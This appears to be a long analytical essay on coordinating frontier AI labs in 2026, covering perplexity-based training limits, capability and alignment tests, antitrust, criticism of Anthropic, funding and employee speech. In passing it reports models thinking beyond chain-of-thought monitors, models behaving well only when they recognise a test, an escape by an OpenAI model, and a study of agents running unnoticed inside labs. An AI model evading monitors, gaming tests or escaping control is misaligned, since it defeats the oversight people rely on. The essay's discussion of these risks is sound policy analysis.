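Suppose the companies agreed on a limit of 0.70 (OpenAI hasn't proposed a figure). Each would track its model's loss during training and pause before reaching 0.70 until it had met an agreed safety milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out. Brockman expects this monitoring to become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Once the companies had met the milestone, they would set the next limit.

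A limit like this has a big advantage over testing finished models because it applies before anyone has built a dangerous one. It is also harder to get around than a limit on computing power, since a better algorithm lets a company build a stronger model with the same chips.

But a limit on loss would have missed most of the progress of the past few years. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss, as Pachocki concedes. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit set a little below GPT-4's loss in 2023 might therefore have allowed GPT-5.2.

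Comparing companies is also difficult because a model's loss per token depends on how it splits text. If two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 800, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, the first scores 0.80 per token and the second 1.00. Microsoft avoided this problem when it published a loss of 0.819 for one of its models, because it splits text the way OpenAI does and had permission to use OpenAI's test data. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggests dividing the total loss by the size of the file instead of the number of tokens.

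The companies would still have to agree on which file to test their models on. OpenAI's main test set is a snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. On such a test, a company that trains heavily on similar code would look more advanced than one whose model is better at biology. A company could also keep similar code out of its training data to stay within the limit.

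OpenAI may have chosen perplexity because it suits OpenAI, as some people suspect. But a limit on loss mainly restrains pretraining, which has been improving quickly at OpenAI since GPT-5.3, so the limit might well hurt OpenAI. The more realistic worry is that OpenAI could argue for a limit that stops its rivals first, because it knows its own losses and can guess when it will reach any given limit.

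### Limits based on tests or waiting periods

Amodei prefers thresholds based on what a model can do. The rules in Anthropic's June proposal would instead apply to any developer that trained a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research. But The Decoder reports that Anthropic expected dangerous models to need less computing power over time and wanted to switch to capability thresholds eventually.

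Capability tests can directly measure the dangers regulators care about, such as help with biological weapons, but the results depend on who runs them and how. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI had changed several published scores for GPT-6 Astra after its launch. Some of the changes made Astra look better and Anthropic's models worse. They may have been honest corrections, but if permission to train a model depended on such scores, no company would want a rival to be able to revise them.

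A deeper problem with alignment tests is that a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as models improve, so the tests would become less reliable as the need for them grew. Perplexity is less likely to be distorted in this way, because developers measure it before most of the training that shapes a model's behaviour.

The waiting period in Amodei's fourth principle doesn't require anyone to measure alignment, but its effect depends on how often new models appear. Anthropic had trained three unreleased models in about four months by October, or roughly one every 40 days. At that rate, the 14-day wait it is now trying still leaves researchers about 26 days to use each new model before the next. The 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law would always keep them at least one generation behind the newest model, so the law would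 slow development much more than the trial does.

Each measure would restrain some companies more than others.

| Measure | Whom it restrains most | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Companies that use their chips inefficiently | Better algorithms |
| Perplexity | Companies that are improving through pretraining | Better reasoning and other gains from later training |
| Capability tests | Companies that are strong in the tested skills | Abilities nobody thought to test |
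| Alignment tests | Companies that look hardest for problems | Models that recognise a test |
| Waiting period | Companies whose AI does much of their research | Capability research that a company labels as safety work |

The measures could work together. A low loss could require a company to stop and run capability and monitoring tests, and the results would determine whether it could continue. OpenAI's proposal would allow this, but neither OpenAI nor Amodei has specified a first limit.

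### Who would check

Altman and Brockman complain that they make major safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. But their essay doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Amodei's answer is to embed evaluators who could look at a training run's loss themselves. To check a shared limit, they would need similar access at every company, and OpenAI's terms are much narrower than Anthropic's. They would also need to look beyond the large pretraining runs, which are relatively hard to hide because they use so many chips. Anthropic is continuing small-scale research during its delay, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). When it starts pretraining in January,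 it may have better methods than it had in November and recover some of the lost time. Companies could do the same under an agreement that covered only the large runs.

### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to sell less or hold back products, because such agreements usually harm customers. A pact to delay the next generation of AI models could look very much like one, even if its purpose were safety. In September, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin.

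Altman and Amodei are probably both right, because they were talking about different things. Altman's examples were independent auditors and safety cases, which a company can adopt by itself. A company also takes much less legal risk by publishing a loss or delaying its own training run than by agreeing with rivals on a cap or a date. But the greater slowdown that Amodei wants in his second step depends on common limits, so it probably needs a government's permission.

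Altman said in July that the hard part was finding a way to slow down that didn't look like collusion or let the largest companies shut out competitors. Critics have since said that Amodei's proposed law would shut out competitors. The start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam, quoted in Freedom Bunker, says it would let the incumbents write the rules. This objection is weaker than it sounds, since the law would apply only to frontier companies, not to start-ups. Le Pogam also objects that Amodei has no plan for aligning the officials who would control the off switch. That objection is stronger, and the Trump administration's treatment of Anthropic is a good reason to take it seriously.

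### Distrust between Anthropic and OpenAI

OpenAI and Anthropic now agree on more than they did a year ago, but their leaders still don't trust each other. In the autumn, unnamed AI executives told reporters that many people at Anthropic believe humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Zvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, says this claim often comes from OpenAI. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, rejects the idea. When Altman and Brockman wrote that every frontier lab should commit to keeping people in control, they may have been criticising Anthropic as well as inviting it to join them.

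Publishing perplexity is a good test of whether the companies can get past this. Ajeya Cotra of METR hopes that other developers will publish their losses, and Zvi has called on Anthropic to do so. Calvin suspects that METR's unredacted report on Anthropic contains them. Anthropic may have a legal reason for staying silent, because securities law restricts what it can say during the quiet period after its share offering, which ends on 14 December. If it published the losses, it would also have to explain why they weren't in its prospectus. If Anthropic still hasn't published them or proposed a better measure some weeks after the quiet period ends, the legal excuse will look much weaker.

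### Companies that stay out and governments that want to win

An agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down would achieve little if Google didn't slow down too. Google kept releasing Gemini 4 models through the autumn, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Meta and xAI would also have to join. Zvi worries that either could satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without taking the exercise seriously. Developers of open-weight models have a further problem, since they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

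Even if every American company joined, a fixed limit would protect them only for about as long as their lead over China lasted. Amodei says another year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, but he estimates that the lead is rarely more than a year. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, they would reach the same limit before he had gained the time he wants. They might take longer without American models to copy, and Amodei hopes to slow them further with chip controls and restrictions on their use of foreign data centres. Such measures, however, increase Chinese suspicion of his plan.

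According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, Democrats taking control of the US Congress in January 2027 improves the chances of a law, but Trump, who rejected Amodei's September plan, could veto it. For now, the companies must rely mostly on voluntary steps, although Amodei says self-regulation isn't enough because one company that refused to comply could endanger everyone.

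### What the companies have given up so far

Some people see the autumn's announcements as the start of real coordination, while others see them as positioning by companies that need investors. The sceptics' best evidence is that, as Zvi reports, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Lawyers word such documents cautiously, but the line does suggest that Anthropic was asking the public to support something it had not yet promised to do.

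The training delay came 11 days after the listing, when Anthropic already had the investors' money, so a wish to sell the shares is a poor explanation for it. The company still cares about its share price, though. *Страх от загуба на контрол* relays a CNBC figure of 5 per cent for that day's rise, while WPXI gives 15.9 per cent.

The delay remains the clearest sacrifice by either company. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks and moved skilled staff away from building the next model. It also benefited, since better protection for its model weights protects its business from theft. Its pause on general releases is less impressive so far, because it had released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier that month. Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

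OpenAI gave up the most time when it paused in September. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is believable, but it followed an escape by one of OpenAI's own models. The same is true of OpenAI's security work after the Hugging Face attack, when it paused a quarter of its production engineering projects.

The loss figures are better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity. No incident forced OpenAI to publish them, they help its rivals judge how far ahead it is, and it can't take them back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who often criticises the company, thanked it for sharing more than Anthropic had. OpenAI did get favourable attention and an early advantage in the argument over which measure to use. Microsoft probably gave up less with its disclosure, which also advertised that its model was about level with the one underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6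 Sol.

Both companies have made real sacrifices, but each chose its own and could stop making them. Neither has yet accepted a limit that a rival or regulator could hold it to.

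## Which organisations get scrutiny, talent and money

Until a regulator can enforce limits on developers, most of the pressure on them comes from critics, job candidates and funders. Where people think that pressure should go depends on which of the four positions they hold. Someone who thinks a careful company at the frontier does the most good will want talented people to join it and worry about criticism that helps its rivals. Someone who thinks every frontier developer is compromised will campaign against the whole industry. Critics of the race framing would put more effort into diplomacy and into correcting what each side believes about the other. Those who favour outsiders want donors to fund work outside the large companies, which already have plenty of money.

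### Whether to criticise the most careful company

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, asked why people who feared AI were so friendly with the companies building it. He imagined oil companies and environmental activists belonging to a single "fossil fuel community", with Exxon and Greenpeace going to the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like this, and that people in the movement even kept founding and investing in AI companies.

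But Alexander didn't conclude that the movement should turn against the companies. He thought a campaign to shame them would mostly hurt "the companies most capable of feeling shame", which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, he argued, companies that cared less about safety would take the lead. He asked whether people would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates and that a 30-year delay might change the answer. He also feared that the movement would lose its alliance with the companies, since they paid for good safety teams and gave them access to the latest models.

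Grace answered the worry about the alliance later that year. She argues that asking for caution is hardly a betrayal of AI researchers, since many of them fear the technology too and presumably none wants to destroy the world. The companies might retaliate, but she thinks people should describe that worry as fear of punishment rather than a duty of loyalty. She also asks who "we" are, because if criticism from safety researchers would ruin their relations with the companies, plenty of other people could criticise instead.

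Her reply to the worry about who leads is less complete. She suggests that if enough people came to disapprove of dangerous AI research, fewer would do it, much as other social norms spread without a treaty. This could work if people disapproved of the whole industry, but it would not help much if only the most careful company's staff and customers cared.

The disagreement depends on how much safer criticism makes each company and how many customers it drives from a careful company to its rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company handles 30 per cent of all AI use and its rivals handle 70 per cent. Each percentage point of use creates 1 unit of risk at the careful company and 2 at a rival, so the total is 170. If criticism makes the careful company 10 per cent safer and no customers leave, the total falls to 167. Each percentage point that moves to a rival adds 1.1 units,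 so the criticism lowers total risk unless the company loses more than about 2.7 points, or one in 11 of its customers. If the criticism also makes the rivals 2 per cent safer, the company can lose about 5.5 points before the criticism raises total risk.

So Alexander's argument is strongest when customers leave easily and rivals ignore the critics. It also requires critics to know which companies are careful, and his own list now looks unreliable. In October 2026 Zvi wrote in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI's cultural problems "clearly run deeper" than Anthropic's. Anyone who held back criticism of OpenAI in 2022 to keep less careful companies from taking the lead was protecting a company that now has a worse reputation for safety.

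### A higher standard for Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using safety branding to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges. They acknowledged that its rivals are racing too, but singled out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". At least 80 people had signed, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Tegmark, a signatory, said Anthropic's leaders are privately "pedal to the metal" on recursive self-improvement.

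The signatories have little else in common. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants the world to stop building superintelligence. Guillaume Verdon is a leading advocate of building AI faster. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Geoffrey Irving once urged DeepMind to scale up its language models. They could agree on the statement because it condemns one company without proposing a policy. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models.

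The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that released the statement, also alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*. This is compatible with Anthropic's backing for SB 53, since a company can try to weaken a bill and then support the result, but it makes that backing less impressive.

A company criticised because it claims to be safe, such as Anthropic, could satisfy the complaint by dropping the claim, which wouldn't make anyone safer. Other companies could learn that promising nothing is the easiest way to avoid being called hypocrites.

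Nate Soares (2026) makes a better argument for a higher standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do so more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who takes on this responsibility has an even greater one "to do everything in your power to *change the circumstances*". The excuse for building it is that nobody can stop the race, so people who rely on that excuse should be working as hard as they can to make stopping possible. Because this duty comes from the excuse rather than from a lab's safety branding, it applies equally to OpenAI or xAI if their leaders use the same excuse.

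Soares thinks Amodei falls short even in how he talks about AI's dangers. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's main concerns weren't about Anthropic, which Coxon denied almost immediately. Hubinger, who works for Amodei, had answered the same question directly.

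### What the criticism has changed

Anthropic seems to respond to critics. Politico published the company's draft federal bill on 16 October. Four days later, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic had called its wording on state laws "not precise enough" and would rewrite it. Zvi reproduces a more specific promise that states would keep an important role in setting standards for independent evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing that states could exceed the federal minimum. The leak and the angry reaction probably account for much of this change, because Anthropic had been circulating the earlier version and had given no sign of wanting to change it.

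The critics also objected that, under the draft, a developer could pay its own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on their findings, and the evaluators wouldn't need a licence. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill by Anthropic's own argument for leading in AI. The company has long said that leading gives it a say in Washington, where it can argue for adequate rules. Once it had that say, it asked for this bill, which Hashim thinks arguably makes blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

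Yet Bullock, in comments that Zvi quotes, also gave Anthropic some credit because other frontier developers hadn't proposed a bill like this. If a company gets days of bad press for a weak proposal while its silent rivals get none, it may keep the next proposal to itself. Critics could reduce this problem, without going easy on bad bills, by asking OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI what they would support and publishing the answers side by side.

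The criticism doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much so far. Its shares opened at $111.50 the day after the statement, about a third above the $83 offer price that The National had reported. The share price reflects the views of investors more than those of customers or recruits, but investors were the people the signatories most wanted to warn. If Anthropic improves under pressure, some of the improvement may also spread to its competitors. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed", but lists among the arguments for it that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

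### Whether xAI, Meta and Chinese developers escape attention

Nobody can measure a developer's share of the total risk precisely, but outsiders clearly know less about some developers than about others. METR studied whether AI agents could run unnoticed inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but its study didn't cover xAI or any Chinese developer. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos received enormous attention. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, the Chinese model that nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, and its developer looks under-examined given the model's capability and safeguards.

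Critics may still achieve more by talking to Anthropic. An American campaign can embarrass a company whose staff and customers read American newspapers, but it has little influence over a developer in Beijing. Pressure there is more likely to come from the Chinese government, which was requiring ethical review committees for AI by April 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #163*. This reasoning doesn't apply to xAI and Meta, which operate under American law and would both have to join any slowdown for it to work.

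One way to correct the imbalance is to judge every company by the same criteria. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs, does this with its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI far more capable than today's), governance and accountability, and information sharing. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top grade, a C-plus, and Google DeepMind received a C. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers received a D or D-minus. These grades predate Anthropic's rewritten safety policy and the hacking incidents of 2026.

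Tegmark's institute ranked Anthropic joint first, and he also signed a statement calling it unsafe. The two are consistent because the top grade was only a C+. No company scored above a D for existential safety. The institute also grades companies that never claimed to be careful, so a company can't avoid scrutiny by making no safety claims.

The Index rewards disclosure to some extent, because the panel relies on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire, and information sharing is one of the six areas. A company with good security that it won't describe could score lower than one with worse security and a long report. Some of this is reasonable, since outsiders shouldn't have to take a company's safety on trust. The low grades for existential safety also suggest that publishing a lot wasn't enough to impress the panel. But the gap between a C+ and a D probably reflects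 openness as well as safety, so it isn't a reliable measure of how dangerous each company is.

### Where talented people go

Career advisers have to take a side in this dispute, because listing a job is a kind of recommendation. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that helps people find careers that do good, has listed safety jobs at frontier developers. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to how 80,000 Hours described the employers. As of April 2024, 80,000 Hours called Anthropic "an AI safety and research company" and said OpenAI had "roles working on AI alignment & safety". Both descriptions were true, but the post argued that they made the companies look more careful than they had been, and that job seekers should be warned about the race.

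The objection is fair, since a young researcher is likely to trust an adviser more than a company's recruiters. But a warning would be more useful than removing the jobs altogether, because testing safeguards and speeding up training are very different roles, even at the same company. Advisers could tell applicants what a job contributes to and whether they will be free to speak about it.

Pay probably matters more than advice, as Karpf suggested when he predicted that poorly paid evaluators would apply for jobs at Anthropic. Developers also recruit from each other. Zvi reports in *AI #154* that in February 2026 OpenAI hired its new head of preparedness, who is responsible for its work on severe risks, from Anthropic. Someone who believes in the race to the top could welcome this, because OpenAI may need a safety specialist more than Anthropic does. The hire is also another sign that staff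 at small evaluators have many well-paid alternatives.

### Funders with a stake in Anthropic

Many AI safety funders also invested in Anthropic. Alexander wrote that most of an early $580 million round came from rationalists and effective altruists who believed the company's pitch about safety. These two overlapping communities have worried about AI for years. Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor, provides most of the money for Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The grant-maker's co-founder Karnofsky and its researcher Carlsmith later joined Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, co-founded the Future of Life Institute and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where Zvi sends AI safety projects that need money.

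Some of Anthropic's opponents see a conspiracy in this. Wilcox (2026) notes in a hostile opinion column, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, that Moskovitz helps to fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which offers grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more and has placed fellows at newspapers including the Guardian. He is right that readers should know who pays for coverage of AI. But the Tarbell Center also publishes Transformer, where Hashim's attack on Anthropic's bill appeared, so the funding evidently doesn't prevent criticism of the company. Wilcox also thinks Coxon's warning was less spontaneous than it looked, because a communications firm was seeking interviews for him. But Coxon was accusing Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, so he is unlikely to have been acting on its behalf.

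A more realistic worry is that groups will soften their criticism without anyone asking them to. The sums may soon be very large. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away a share of their wealth, which at the offer price comes to about $112 billion from their Anthropic shares alone. One per cent of that would give AI safety groups $1.1 billion, almost 16 times what METR raised in six months. Many groups would then depend on people who built Anthropic, and the value of future gifts would rise and fall with its share price.

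This money could do a great deal of good, and refusing all of it would leave independent work much smaller than it could be. The donors could give it in a lump sum to an outside foundation whose trustees they don't choose, and grantees could publish how much of their funding comes from people with Anthropic shares. Money from elsewhere helps too. Zvi mentions a $500 million initiative called Humanity AI, though that is less than 0.1 per cent of what Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing.

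Funders also have to choose between outreach to experts and outreach to the public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises AI safety people for spending years talking mainly to researchers, executives and policymakers in private. Politicians respond to voters, and most Americans don't want AI to continue on its present course. If every developer is compromised, public campaigns deserve much more of the money. Grace reported in 2022 that she had no trouble discussing the danger with strangers, including Uber drivers. Coxon's post about his resignation had nearly 150 million views by September 2026, according to Olson.

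### Whether worried employees should say so publicly

Coxon and Zarkesh spoke out when they left Anthropic, and Bagiński and Buteau think people who stay should speak out too. They want employees who joined a frontier developer to reduce extinction risk, and who would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race, to say publicly that a saner world would not build these systems until it knew how to do so safely. They also want those with influence inside a company to press it to promise not to retaliate, and to say so publicly if it refuses. They would have everyone else praise employees who speak out and be "deeply skeptical" of the motives of those who join and stay silent.

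They argue that silence keeps people from finding out how many others share their fears. They also think that working at a frontier developer can change a person's values, and almost certainly will if the person hides what they believe. Finally, they argue that silent employees make it easier for colleagues who joined for the money or the excitement to claim the same noble motive.

The most basic objection is that many worried employees don't want a ban. In the comments collected in *Safety researchers should take public stance*, one person supports a global ban or pause and calls the current approach "completely insane", while another disagrees that pushing for a ban is the best plan. The norm as written doesn't cover someone with the second view, but outsiders would suspect them anyway, because they can't tell that person apart from someone who wants a ban and is afraid to say so.

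Speaking out is also much riskier for some people than for others. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish and post around 2022. A former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. OpenAI fired three safety employees this autumn, so a junior researcher there has good reason to be careful. Hubinger could say that AI might kill everyone without losing his job, but he is a senior figure at a company whose chief executive has issued similar warnings.

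Praise could also make employees' statements about the race less informative. If an employee's friends will admire them for joining a frontier developer as long as they denounce the race, people who want the job for other reasons will learn to denounce it. They would risk little by doing so at a tolerant company like Anthropic, and the norm would give them the same cover it was meant to remove. Public statements are most informative where the employer dislikes them. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October before he criticised the company's safety culture, and Zvi notes that Robinson isn't even very worried about extinction.

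A narrower norm would avoid most of these problems. Employees could state their honest estimate of the danger and what they would want governments to do, whether or not that includes a ban, and companies could promise in writing not to punish them for it. Colleagues can also make speaking out less risky by doing it together, as more than 1,100 did in July when they signed the letter on pacing. Signing with so many others takes less courage than Hubinger's post did, but a company can't easily fire everyone who signs.
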